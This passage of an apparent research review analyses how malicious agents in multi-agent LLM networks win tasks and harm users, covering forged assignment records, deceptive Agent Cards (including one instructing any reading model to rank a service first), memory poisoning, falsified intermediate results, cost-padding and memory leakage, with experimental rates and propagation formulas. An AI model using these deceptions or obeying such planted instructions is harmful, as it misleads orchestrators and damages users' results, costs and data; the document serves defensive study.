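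Using a stronger model as the orchestrator is not enough to keep malicious agents from winning tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol, which Zhang and colleagues single out for its strong performance as an agent, was the easiest of the six models to persuade. When it was the orchestrator, malicious agents got involved in 73 to 85 percent of tasks, depending on which of the six models they ran on. Six models are too few to show that more capable orchestrators are generally easier to persuade.

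How well a tactic worked depended on the model acting as orchestrator. In another set of runs, one model played every role. When the malicious agent claimed a wider role without evidence, it got into 83 percent of tasks with GPT-5.6-Sol and 80 percent with GLM-5.3, but only 16 percent with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 1 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gemini and DeepSeek usually rejected the unsupported claim, but forged records of earlier assignments raised the rate to 99 percent with Gemini and 53 percent with DeepSeek.

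Attackers could also work through other agents. With all six models, misleading honest agents into recommending the attacker was more effective than using accomplices that refused requests unless they came through the attacker. With Kimi K3, the rates were 70 percent for misled agents and 9 percent for accomplices. But attacks that involved other agents were easier to notice. When the attacker ran on Qwen3.8-Flash, these attacks lowered task success by 3 to 22 points, and a larger share of them ended in advice rather than a takeover.

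The effect grew with repeated attacks. Zhang and colleagues placed several attacks in one continuous sequence of tasks, with a growing number of ordinary tasks between them. After three attacks, Gemini 3.6 Flash involved the malicious agent in every task they checked. Kimi K3 involved it in about 20 percent of the checked tasks after one attack and nearly 90 percent after nine. A provider that receives legitimate work every day has many chances to attack, so a rate measured after a single attempt may underestimate the rate in a long-running service.

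Memory can prolong the effect after the attacker stops. In one run of 100 tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, the last of nine attacks came at task 63. Zhang and colleagues tracked the rate over the 15 most recent ordinary tasks. It stayed near zero at first, rose to between 20 and 30 percent as the attacks accumulated, and peaked at about 67 percent near task 80. The orchestrator had stored the attacker's claims in its memory and kept acting on them. The rate later declined as ordinary experience built up, but did not return to zero.

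This result comes from a single run, and the peak of 67 percent is only ten tasks in a window of 15. The run is better evidence that the delayed effect can happen than of how large it usually is. If the effect is common, an observer who looks for suspicious messages at the time of a diversion will often find none, because the malicious agent sent them many tasks earlier.

The benchmark is a simulation with one fixed structure, and the honest agents always ran on the same model as the orchestrator. Zhang and colleagues caution that their figures describe the configurations they tested, not how common the problem is in deployed systems. They also placed the malicious agent among the nine themselves, so the benchmark does not measure how often a malicious provider would get that far in practice. For agents found through open discovery, that depends on the first two routes.

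### From laboratory rates to the open web

None of these percentages can stand in for the diversion rate of a real network. For tasks won through descriptions, the rate is roughly a product of three quantities:

*d* ≈ *p* × *g* × *w*

Here *p* is the share of tasks for which a deceptive agent reaches the orchestrator's shortlist, *g* is how much the deception raises its chance of being hired, and *w* is the share of those extra wins in which a better option lost. In Sneh and colleagues' DeepSeek contests, the attacker's tool increased its share from 20 to 82 percent, so *g* was about 0.6. The tool was always among the candidates, so *p* was 1, and the competing tools were equally good, so *w* was 0.

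Suppose instead that a deceptive agent reaches the shortlist for one task in a hundred, gains the same advantage there, and is always worse than the agent it displaces. Then *d* is 0.006, or six tasks in a thousand. The laboratory result is compatible with either a negligible or a severe problem, depending on how many deceptive agents are listed and how often searches return them.

The best field evidence on that point is the census by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, which found about one public card for every 116,000 domains. The labelers considered 28 of the 310 cards, or 9 percent, suspicious or malicious.

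Guirao Aguilera and colleagues labeled only one card malicious, that of a service for analyzing cryptocurrencies. Amid ordinary marketing claims, it includes an instruction for any model that reads it to rank the service first when recommending tools of that type. Under the fixed rules in their filter, SECCARD, the card was only suspicious, but the filter's language-model judges classified it as malicious. The card shows that at least one operator has tried to steer agents in public. It doesn't document a diversion, because it doesn't show that any orchestrator obeyed or that the service is worse than its competitors.

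The low count is only partly reassuring because the labelers judged only the text. The census also weights every domain equally, but one deceptive card that a popular registry returns for thousands of searches could divert more tasks than dozens that orchestrators never fetch.

The risk depends as much on who chooses an entry as on how many entries are malicious. One agent can hire another without a person reading the second agent's Agent Card. With tools and skills, a person often decides what to install before the model chooses among the installed items, so a malicious entry in a tool registry may have to deceive a person before it can influence a model. This protection is limited because, as Shi and colleagues note, the operator of an MCP server can change a tool's description after the user's agent has approved it.

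## What happens to the user's task after diversion

An agent that wins a task controls the result, how long the work takes and what happens to the data that came with the task. A malicious operator may want the task to fail, but one that is after fees or customer data has good reason to return sound work, because the orchestrator will then probably use its agent again. Two networks with the same diversion rate can therefore leave their users with very different losses.

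### Five outcomes and what the user can notice

Security specialists usually classify attacks by whether they damage the integrity of results, the availability of a service or the confidentiality of data. *MalTool* (2026) applies this classification to malicious tools, and Laws and colleagues apply it to agents that delegate work to one another. A diverted task can end in five ways for the person waiting for the contract review.

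| Outcome | In the contract review | What the user can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The review names the wrong party as liable | Nothing, unless the user checks the contract |
| No answer | The review never arrives | The missing review |
| Late or costly answer | The review is right but takes far longer or costs far more | The delay, and the cost if the bill is itemized |
| Correct answer, data exposed | The provider sells a copy of the contract | Nothing at the time |
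| Correct answer, no visible harm | An unneeded agent passes the job to the right one | Nothing |

A single task can combine several of these outcomes, such as a late answer that is also wrong. The planner can also change the outcome by hiring another agent when the first never replies, so the user gets a late review instead of none. A data leak and a harmless detour look the same to the user, because they differ only in what the provider did with its copy of the contract.

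Research on people who supervise agents supports the last column. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed checks, or defective code that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, even when they felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. These participants could inspect and run the code, whereas someone who receives a finished review from an orchestrator may not even know that another agent wrote part of it.

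People also judge answers by features that a bad provider can easily supply, including the fluent style that a confident-wrong result has by definition. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluency or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

Seeing an AI's answers does little to help people catch its mistakes, according to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). One analysis covered 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI had answered incorrectly. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but by only about 5 points on those it got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

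Delay and wasted effort are easier to recognize. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure in delegated work. Among the most common was an agent that kept running without making progress, while the fewest participants had encountered exposure of sensitive information. Either such exposure is rare or users seldom find out about it. The second explanation is plausible because participants also rated the more severe failures as harder to notice.

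### Why the success rate can hide diversion

Suppose that malicious agents divert a share *d* of all tasks. Let *f*<sub>0</sub> be the failure rate of the tasks they leave alone and *f*<sub>1</sub> the conditional failure rate, which is the share of diverted tasks that end in failure. The user's overall failure rate, *F*, is the average of the two, weighted by how often each case occurs:

*F* = (1 − *d*) *f*<sub>0</sub> + *d* *f*<sub>1</sub>

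Subtracting *f*<sub>0</sub> from both sides gives the increase in failures:

*F* − *f*<sub>0</sub> = *d* (*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>0</sub>)

This difference measures the damage from diversion if the diverted tasks were no harder than the others to begin with. It depends on a product, so it is small whenever *f*<sub>1</sub> is close to *f*<sub>0</sub>, however large *d* is.

In a hypothetical network, 10 percent of tasks fail without any attack. If a discreet attacker diverts 60 percent of tasks and handles them almost as well as the proper agents would, with 13 percent failing, the overall failure rate rises to 11.8 percent. If a destructive attacker instead diverts only 5 percent of tasks but ruins them all, the rate rises to 14.5 percent. The discreet attacker diverts twelve times as many tasks but causes less than half as many additional failures.

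The discreet attacker is also much harder to detect statistically. An operator comparing failure rates before and after the attack began would need about 2,300 tasks in each period for a rise of 1.8 points to be statistically significant by the usual test, and about 400 for a rise of 4.5 points.

Attacks clearly lower task success in some experiments and barely lower it in others. Zhang and colleagues found both results within SUA-Arena, where attacks barely lowered task success for most orchestrators but clearly lowered it for GPT-5.6-Sol.

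The relation also depends on what counts as a failure. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (2025) tested agents in ten simulated jobs, such as managing a portfolio. Each agent held an invented user's personal details, with an instruction not to disclose them. When the attacker knew the job and its usual tools, three open models called the malicious tool up to 94 percent of the time, and the privacy leakage score reached 92 percent. Task success remained as high as 98 percent. The models are now old, but how to count failures is still a problem. Here *f*<sub>1</sub> is close to *f*<sub>0</sub> if only unfinished tasks count as failures, but far from it if leaked personal data also counts.

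Checking the answer cannot prevent this kind of loss, because a provider that summarizes the contract must have the text before it returns anything. The provider may also receive more than the job requires. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes malicious tools that get an agent to include the user's prompt, the conversation history and the list of installed tools in an ordinary request.

Costs can also rise without the task visibly failing. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified tool servers to draw agents into long series of calls before delivering the correct result. On one benchmark with Llama-3.3-70B, 98.1 percent of requests succeeded with the normal servers, and 96.2 percent succeeded but cost more with the modified ones. Average output rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens, the units of text by which model companies bill. The agents had chosen these tools legitimately,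 so no task was diverted, but a provider that obtained a task through deception could raise costs in the same way.

### One malicious agent among four

Laws and colleagues measured in the most detail what a malicious agent can do once a task reaches it. They used AgentNet, a system in which agents delegate tasks hop by hop and any agent that judges the task complete returns the answer to the user.

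The tasks came from HiddenBench, a benchmark based on experiments with human groups (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*). All agents know shared facts that favor a wrong option, and each also knows some facts that the others don't. They can find the right option only by combining what they know.

In one task, a team of agents must choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. Every agent knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the other two places have supplies or shelter. The remaining facts are split among separate agents. They are that the river is just below the bridge to West City, that a dam upstream is about to release water, that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts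 make North Hill the right choice. A wrong answer to such a task can look reasonable to a user who knows only the shared facts.

Li, Naito and Shirado found that teams of agents running on 15 earlier models averaged 30.1 percent on the benchmark's 65 tasks, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the facts. Frontier models have since improved. In Laws and colleagues' tests without an attacker, a team running on GPT-6.1 Sol got 91 percent right, while a team running on Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, got 38 percent.

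Each team of four agents first practiced on 20 tasks with known answers, which let them learn who was good at what. Laws and colleagues then gave them 20 new tasks, with five trials of each, for 100 runs per attack and model. In every run, one randomly chosen agent was malicious. It could see the original task, the other agents' advertised abilities and any work that reached it, but not their memories or their messages to one another.

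The malicious agent received its tasks in the ordinary way and often held a fact the team needed, so sending it a task was not in itself a diversion. The experiments are most useful as evidence about *f*<sub>1</sub>, the failure rate once a malicious agent has a task.

### Wrong answers

Five attacks were designed to make the team give a wrong answer. The table covers only runs where the team had answered correctly without an attacker, 91 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 38 for Qwen3.8-27B. Each cell gives GPT-6.1 Sol first and Qwen second. The last column is the product of the two before it, assuming that every run that never reached the attacker stayed correct.

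| What the malicious agent does | Runs that reached it | Share of those spoiled | Share of all correct runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a wrong answer itself | 71% / 61% | 100% / 100% | 71% / 61% |
| Gets an honest agent to return one | 73% / 58% | 86% / 91% | 63% / 53% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 71% / 55% | 46% / 86% | 33% / 47% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 69% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 69% / 50% |
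| Alters the record of completed work | 74% / 66% | 43% / 56% | 32% / 37% |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, direct falsification reached about 65 of the 91 runs and spoiled them all, which would leave about 26 correct answers in 100 runs. False intermediate results reached just as many runs but spoiled only about 30, which would leave 61 correct answers. Direct falsification did more than twice as much damage, although the attacker had almost the same access in both cases.

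When the attacker tried to hide by telling an honest agent to return a wrong answer, that agent sometimes recognized that the answer was false and gave the correct one.

Users cannot tell from the response time that an answer is wrong, and might even prefer a compromised team because it responds faster. Direct falsification cut the average time to 40 percent of normal with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30 percent with Qwen, because the attacker ended the task early. With false intermediate results, GPT-6.1 Sol took 90 percent of its normal time.

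Laws and colleagues attribute Qwen's higher spoilage rates to its being the weaker model, and so more likely to fail when given an extra false result. Chance may also contribute, since a team that gets only 38 percent of its runs right may fail on a second attempt even without an attacker. This method would count that failure as a success for the attack. The problem should be much smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose team rarely fails without an attacker.

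### Steering work to the least capable agent

Four other attacks were meant to waste time or money. The next table again lists GPT-6.1 Sol first and Qwen second. In the attack rows, accuracy, time, tokens and hops cover only runs that reached the malicious agent. The multiples compare those runs with the average run without an attack.

| What the malicious agent does | Runs that reached it | Correct answers | Time | Input tokens | Hops |
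|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 91% / 38% | 45 s / 197 s | 24,440 / 20,928 | 2.9 / 1.9 |
| Gives the task to the least capable peer | 63% / 42% | 74% / 43% | 2.7× / 2.3× | 3.7× / 1.6× | 6.7× / 3.3× |
| Has an honest agent keep sending the task back | 64% / 51% | 82% / 28% | 2.4× / 2.1× | 3.5× / 2.3× | 12.3× / 9.8× |
| Pads the task with extra text | 69% / 52% | 84% / 38% | 1.3× / 1.4× | 7.7× / 1.5× | 1.4× / 1.4× |
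| Appoints itself coordinator | 69% / 52% | 79% / 37% | 2.7× / 3.2× | 5.8× / 4.1× | 12.3× / 8.6× |

Giving work to the least capable peer is the attack closest to plain diversion. The malicious agent only has to make a bad routing decision whenever it can, without lying about the task or altering anyone's results. Yet with GPT-6.1 Sol, this attack lowered accuracy more than any of the other three attacks, from 91 to 74 percent in the runs that reached the attacker.

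Those runs averaged between 19 and 20 hops instead of about three. With only four agents, a task passed that many times must return to the same agents repeatedly, and each return to the malicious agent gives it another chance to send the task to the weakest one. The time rose less steeply, from 45 seconds to about two minutes, so the average hop took about 6 seconds instead of 16. This suggests that many agents passed the task on after doing little or no work.

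The relation for *F* gives the effect on the whole team. The attack diverted 63 percent of runs, of which 26 percent failed. If the other 37 percent of runs failed at the usual rate of 9 percent, then:

*F* = 0.37 × 0.09 + 0.63 × 0.26 ≈ 0.20

Bad routing by one agent would raise the team's failure rate from 9 to 20 percent. A user with a single request would have trouble noticing, because a two-minute wait may only mean that the question was hard. An operator who could count how many times the request passed between agents could detect the problem much more easily.

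Qwen's accuracy was 43 percent in the runs that reached the attacker, compared with 38 percent normally. Laws and colleagues suggest that the extra hops gave the agents more opportunities to share and combine their facts. This is plausible for a team that tends to answer too early, but the evidence is weak. Only 42 runs reached the attacker, and they produced about 18 correct answers, where the normal rate would have produced about 16. When an honest agent kept sending the task back, which also added many hops, Qwen's accuracy fell to 28 percent.

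The two models' padding results are not directly comparable because Laws and colleagues had to add less text for Qwen to avoid overflowing its 32,768-token context window. GPT-6.1 Sol's result better indicates how much such an attack can cost. The model read 7.7 times as many tokens as usual but took only 1.3 times as long, so the attack would be much easier to notice from the bill than from the delay.

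All four attacks lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy, by 7 to 17 points. *Who's the Mole?* (2025), an earlier experiment, separated delay from wrong answers more clearly. When malicious team members delayed the work, accuracy stayed close to normal on every type of task, but this attack used more tokens than any other. In teams without a coordinator, two other kinds of malicious behavior lowered the success rate on a programming benchmark from 84 percent to 55 and 51 percent.

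### Leaked information

In the last group of attacks, the malicious agent tried to obtain private information from other agents. It mainly targeted their memory, where AgentNet agents keep records of earlier tasks and the work done on them. Laws and colleagues scored leakage by how closely the text the attacker obtained matched the original wording.

| What the malicious agent seeks | Leakage, GPT-6.1 Sol | Leakage, Qwen3.8-27B |
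|---|---|---|
| One agent's relevant memories | 94% | 55% |
| Every honest agent's relevant memories | 93% | 55% |
| The model that another agent runs on | 66% | 52% |
| Another agent's standing instructions | 1% | 33% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the stronger model, revealed memories more often than Qwen, which refused more of these requests. When Qwen complied, it disclosed about as many entries as GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol revealed its standing instructions less often than Qwen, probably because developers have trained it not to. The figures of 94 and 93 percent apply only to the memories that AgentNet retrieved as relevant to the current task, not to everything the agents had stored.

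These runs would look fairly normal to a user. With GPT-6.1 Sol, runs with attacks on memory took 1.1 to 1.3 times as long as usual, and the team still answered 83 to 90 percent of the affected tasks correctly. The user who submitted the current task may also have lost nothing, since the leaked records concern earlier work. In a commercial service, that work could belong to other customers, whose tasks might have gone to the right agents and ended well months before, so neither *d* nor *F*, as the service calculates them today, would reflect their loss. If an audit starts only when a user suspects something, as Laws and colleagues allow for theirs, it might never start.

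### How far the results apply

The malicious agent was one of four on each team, which largely explains how often tasks reached it. If each hop reaches a different agent, an average run of 2.9 hops has about a 73 percent chance of including a randomly chosen agent. With Qwen's 1.9 hops, the chance is 47 percent. The corresponding measured rates in the delay and cost attacks were 63 to 69 percent and 42 to 52 percent. In a network of 100 agents that all received equal traffic, a 2.9-hop run would meet a single malicious agent only about 3 percent of the time. The failure rate after contact is therefore more likely to apply to other networks than the contact rate is.

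Even the failure rate after contact depends on the benchmark. HiddenBench scatters essential facts among the agents by design, so a team cannot replace an unreliable member, whereas a contract planner that hires a bad summarizer can ask a second one to read the same clauses. But an error in a long review may be harder to find than one in most HiddenBench tasks, which have one verifiable answer from a short list of options.

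The comparisons of accuracy under the delay and leakage attacks are also slightly uneven, because they set runs that reached the attacker against all runs without an attack, and tasks that pass through more agents may differ in difficulty from those that end early. Repeated trials of only 20 tasks provide less independent evidence than 100 separate tasks would, so a gap of two or three points between attacks means little, but the drop from 91 to 74 percent is large enough to take seriously.

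Laws and colleagues excluded collusion from their study. In an open network, one operator could run several agents, and a second malicious agent could confirm a false claim or send a task back to the first. They also did not measure the effect of the simplest way to harm a user, which is to accept a task and never answer. Their attacker was allowed to drop tasks, but none of the thirteen attacks they tested relied on doing so.

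## How a bad result spreads along a chain of agents

The result of a diverted task often becomes another agent's input, so the user's loss also depends on honest agents later in the chain. An error propagates when a bad input makes a later agent's output wrong. Masking occurs when the error doesn't affect the later output. Correction occurs when a later agent notices the error and repairs or discards the result.

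### One false statement in a five-agent task

Suppose that a contract obliges a supplier to cover its customer's losses, up to a cap of one million dollars that appears in a separate clause. The customer asks for a review, and five agents work on it in turn:

1. Agent A extracts the indemnification clauses correctly.
2. Agent B, which won its task with a false Agent Card, summarizes the clauses and swaps the parties, so that the customer appears to owe the supplier.
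3. Agent C looks up the cross-references, finds the cap and records that the customer may owe up to one million dollars.
4. Agent D calculates how much insurance the customer needs to cover this sum.
5. Agent E writes the review and advises the customer to buy the insurance or renegotiate.

Agents C, D and E all did competent work on what they received. The final advice may not mention who indemnifies whom, which makes it hard to trace the error back to agent B. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) similarly tracks errors by splitting each response into single claims and checking them at every agent.

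The swap would be masked, and so harmless, if the customer had asked only how large the cap is, because the answer is one million dollars whichever party owes it. If the clause on the cap refers to the supplier's liability, Agent C could notice the contradiction and correct the error. Agent D could not do this if it receives C's notes but not the contract.

A later agent can also override a correct answer with a wrong one. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish this from propagation and correction. They trained a model on records of completed runs to estimate the risk that each agent's answer is wrong. For every handover, the model learns separate effects of a correct and an incorrect sender on the receiver's risk. If the receiver copies what it gets, for example, a correct sender should lower that risk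 and an incorrect one should raise it.

This method was better than the baseline at ranking wrong answers above right ones, by about 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is modest, and Ganguly and colleagues tested only small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain still suggests that how an agent used a message contains information about errors that its answer alone does not.

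### Multiplying the hops

In Mittal's basic calculation, the reliability of a chain is the product of the probabilities *r<sub>k</sub>* that each hop *k* succeeds. This assumes that hops fail independently and that the final answer is right only when every hop is right. Under these assumptions, three agents that are each right 85 percent of the time produce a correct final answer about 61 percent of the time.

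Diversion lowers the average reliability of a hop, *r*, which is a weighted average like the failure rate *F*. Take a hypothetical network in which an honest hop is right with probability 0.98, a diverted one is right with probability 0.1, and attackers divert 5 percent of hops:

*r* = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.936

Five such hops all succeed with probability 0.936<sup>5</sup>, or about 72 percent. Without diversion, the probability would be 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 90 percent. Attackers divert only one hop in twenty, but about 23 percent of five-hop tasks include at least one diverted hop. Diversion lowers the success rate more in longer chains, by 4 percentage points for a single hop and 30 points for ten.

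A check between hops can recover part of this loss. Suppose that it catches a share *v* of wrong results, never rejects a correct one, and triggers one fresh retry, in which the orchestrator chooses an agent all over again. The hop then succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if the check catches the error and the second attempt is right:

*r*′ = *r* + (1 − *r*) *v* *r*

With *v* = 0.5, this gives 0.936 + 0.064 × 0.5 × 0.936, or about 0.966 per hop and 84 percent for five hops.

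The gain is much smaller if the orchestrator sends the retry back to the same agent. An honest agent will probably answer correctly the second time, which raises the reliability of an honest hop to about 0.990. A malicious agent can return a wrong answer again, so the reliability of a diverted hop rises only from 0.1 to 0.145. The weighted average of the two is 0.948.

| Arrangement | Success per hop | Success over five hops |
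|---|---|---|
| No diversion, no check | 0.980 | 90% |
| 5% of hops diverted, no check | 0.936 | 72% |
| Same, with a check and a fresh retry | 0.966 | 84% |
| Same, with a check and a retry by the same agent | 0.948 | 76% |

The check is equally good at detecting errors in the last two rows. The difference comes entirely from who does the work again.

### What the multiplication leaves out

The product treats every error as fatal, so it has no room for masking or correction. To include them, let *x<sub>k</sub>* be the probability that the result is correct after hop *k*, and *c* the probability that an agent turns a wrong input into a correct output. Then

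*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *r* *x<sub>k</sub>* + *c* (1 − *x<sub>k</sub>*)

If *c* is 0, this reduces to the simple product. If *c* is 0.2, the five-hop chain with diversion and no separate check succeeds 81 percent of the time instead of 72 percent. As the chain gets longer, its success rate levels off near 76 percent instead of falling toward zero.

The value of *c* depends heavily on the model. In the tests by Laws and colleagues, teams using GPT-6.1 Sol recovered from a false intermediate result much more often than teams using Qwen3.8-27B.

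Independence is a stronger assumption, and real networks can violate it in either direction. Suppose attackers still divert 5 percent of hops, but all of those hops belong to one task in twenty, perhaps because those tasks draw on a registry full of deceptive cards. The other nineteen tasks succeed at the normal rate of 90 percent, so the overall rate is about 86 percent, well above 72 percent. The average improves because many of the diversions hit tasks that have already gone wrong. However, anyone who submits one of the affected tasks will almost certainly get a wrong answer.

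Other dependencies make matters worse, such as the shared blind spots that Mittal describes. If agents B and C run on the same model, C may find B's mistake convincing, which lowers *c*. A checking agent on the same model may also miss the mistake, which lowers *v*. Attackers can also choose where to act. A malicious agent that wins the task after the last check faces no check, and one that passes the task to an accomplice makes a second diversion more likely than the first.

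An error in input that all agents share is especially damaging. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this with three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents, on questions that require facts from several documents. When they put a factual error into the shared input, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points.

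This is probably because the other agents still had a clean copy to work from. The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement when nothing was wrong, but its teams lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was false. A deceptive provider could therefore do far more harm by winning the job of gathering facts for everyone than by winning one of several parallel parts.

Finding the faulty agent afterward is difficult because honest agents downstream also produce altered work. In another test, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and tried to locate it. When they picked the agent whose output had changed most, they were right 43 percent of the time. They were right 77 percent of the time with a method that first subtracted the changes each agent had inherited from earlier agents, and false alarms fell from 23 to 5 percent.

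### When later agents notice an error

Whether agents correct an error depends partly on how easy it is to notice. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted one faulty agent in each of six multi-agent systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. These models are several generations old, but the experiments show in detail how correction succeeds and fails.

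The researchers either instructed the faulty agent to make errors that were hard to spot or inserted errors into its otherwise honest work. In programming tasks, syntax errors did less damage than code that ran but did the wrong thing. In three of the systems, making a larger share of each faulty message wrong even improved the results, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections.

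A planted error could also lead to the repair of an older one. In one case, the researchers added a bug to a Fibonacci program that already had one. A second agent spotted the new bug and asked for a fix, and the first agent then repaired both. But all six systems could accept faulty code if it included a false comment that the bug had been fixed. A malicious provider can easily add a similar false assurance to its result.

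Agents may also fail to correct errors because their instructions tell them to do only their own part. In a three-agent programming system, a faulty coder lowered the success rate from 76.2 to 43.3 percent. When Huang and colleagues told every agent that it could challenge the work it received, the rate recovered to 70.7 percent with the same models. The models were already capable of a higher *c* in the formula, but their roles kept them from achieving it.

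Longer discussion did not have the same effect. In a system of two agents that took turns, programs that ended up correct despite the planted errors took 8.9 rounds on average, and those that ended up wrong took 11.6. The agents spent more effort on the hard cases but still failed to solve them.

### Structure and position

Huang and colleagues compared three structures. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat system, agents exchange messages as equals. In a hierarchical system, some agents discuss the work with one another while a higher-level agent directs or judges it. One faulty agent lowered performance by 23.7 percent in linear systems, 10.5 percent in flat ones and 5.5 percent in hierarchical ones. The structures ranked in the same order for both models and both ways of introducing errors.

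Their explanation is that the higher-level agent sees several versions of the same answer and can reject a bad one. In a linear chain, each agent receives only one version.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The losses for hierarchical systems are larger in the paper's conclusion, at 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the two ways of introducing errors. One linear and one flat system handled only programming, which suffered most of the four kinds of task, and this may have widened their gap with the hierarchical systems. More importantly, the faulty agent in both hierarchical systems was a subordinate, so the results show how well a sound superior limits the damage one can do.

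In two other systems, the researchers corrupted the agent that assigns the work. Programming scores fell to 25.3 percent in one system and 22.0 percent in the other, compared with 29.3 and 26.8 percent when they corrupted the agent that does the work. These gaps amount to only seven or eight problems on the 164-problem benchmark, so they are weak evidence that a faulty planner is more dangerous than a faulty worker.

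*Who's the Mole?* compared teams of equals, teams with a central coordinator, and layered teams, in which an analyst divides the task, specialists solve the parts and a validator combines them. All agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the malicious agent took a random role. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved without and with the malicious agent.

| Task and malicious behavior | Equals | Central coordinator | Layers |
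|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, asserting false facts | 84 → 55 | 72 → 61 | 76 → 66 |
| Programming, shifting the question | 84 → 51 | 72 → 56 | 76 → 62 |
| School mathematics, asserting false facts | 96 → 67 | 93 → 84 | 94 → 73 |
| School mathematics, shifting the question | 96 → 89 | 93 → 87 | 94 → 69 |
| General knowledge, promoting an inferior answer | 85 → 73 | 76 → 62 | 84 → 72 |

Coordination reduced the damage in programming but not in general knowledge. Part of the difference in programming arises because the teams of equals started from a higher score. The paper describes layered teams as highly robust, but shifting the question lowered their mathematics score by 25 points, far more than it lowered the other teams' scores. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The paper warns that a malicious coordinator could make a centralized team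 very vulnerable, but it does not test that case separately.

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious agent at the center, using six newer models that included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Groups of six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one agent instructed to defend a wrong answer throughout. Half of the questions asked which software tool suits a given request, which is close to a routing decision.

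For questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker, the researchers measured the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one when an attacker was present. This share was 65 percent when the attacker was at the hub through which all messages passed, 33 percent when all agents could message each other, and 24 percent when the attacker was at the edge of a hub-based network.

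A model of human opinion, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, fits these discussions well. It describes agent *i*'s belief in the next round as

*b<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = *γ* *s<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *γ*) [*α* *b<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + (1 − *α*) *p<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)]

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's initial belief, *b<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is its current belief, and *p<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the average belief of its neighbors, weighted by how much it trusts each of them. *γ* measures attachment to the initial belief, and *α* measures reluctance to change the current one. If *γ* is 0 for all honest agents and one attacker never changes its answer, the whole connected group eventually adopts that answer, even if the attacker is no more competent or trusted than anyone else.

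An attacker cannot completely take over a group whose honest agents keep some attachment to their initial beliefs, but its influence still depends on its position. Let *ψ* be the weight that honest agents end up giving to their neighbors rather than to their own initial view. An attacker at the hub of a network of *N* agents contributes a share of 1/*N* + *ψ*(*N* − 1)/*N* to the group's final average opinion. With six agents and *ψ* = 0.5, this share is 58 percent. If agents trust all their neighbors equally, the share is 31 percent in a fully connected group and 23 percent for an attacker at the edge of the hub network. These are shares of opinion, not rates of changed answers, and 0.5 is an arbitrary value, but Abedini and colleagues prove that the three positions rank in the same order for any *ψ* between 0 and 1.

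The result helps to reconcile the earlier findings. A hierarchy limits the harm a malicious worker can do because a sound superior is between the worker and the user, but the same structure gives a malicious superior access to everyone. In a service network, a malicious agent that wins one subtask from an honest orchestrator is therefore much less dangerous than one that becomes the orchestrator or an agent that other agents consult.

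The experiment is a limited guide to delegation because its agents could form their own answer before hearing from others. An agent that receives a finished summary may have no initial view of its own (a *γ* close to 0), which would make it easier to mislead.

Newer experiments confirm that position matters, but they do not repeat Huang and colleagues' comparison on frontier models. Yu and colleagues come closest, testing both sequential and hierarchical arrangements. With a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, an error in the shared input cut accuracy from 38 to 8 percent in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34 to 28 percent in an arrangement with a feedback loop. Communication among many agents may help little if they all start from the same false information.

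### Errors that stay in memory

An error in a one-way chain stops spreading at the end of the chain. If the agents have memory, the error can return when they reread earlier messages during the same task or use stored results in later tasks.

Xie and colleagues studied repeated rereading by planting a single false claim in a group and tracking it over several rounds. They model the probability *s* that an agent has adopted the claim as

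*s*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*(*t*) + (1 − *s*(*t*)) *f*(*t*)

The first term covers agents that hold the claim and drop it at a rate *δ*. The second covers agents that don't hold it and pick it up from others with probability *f*, which depends on how many of an agent's neighbors hold the claim and on *β*, the chance that one neighbor passes it on in a round.

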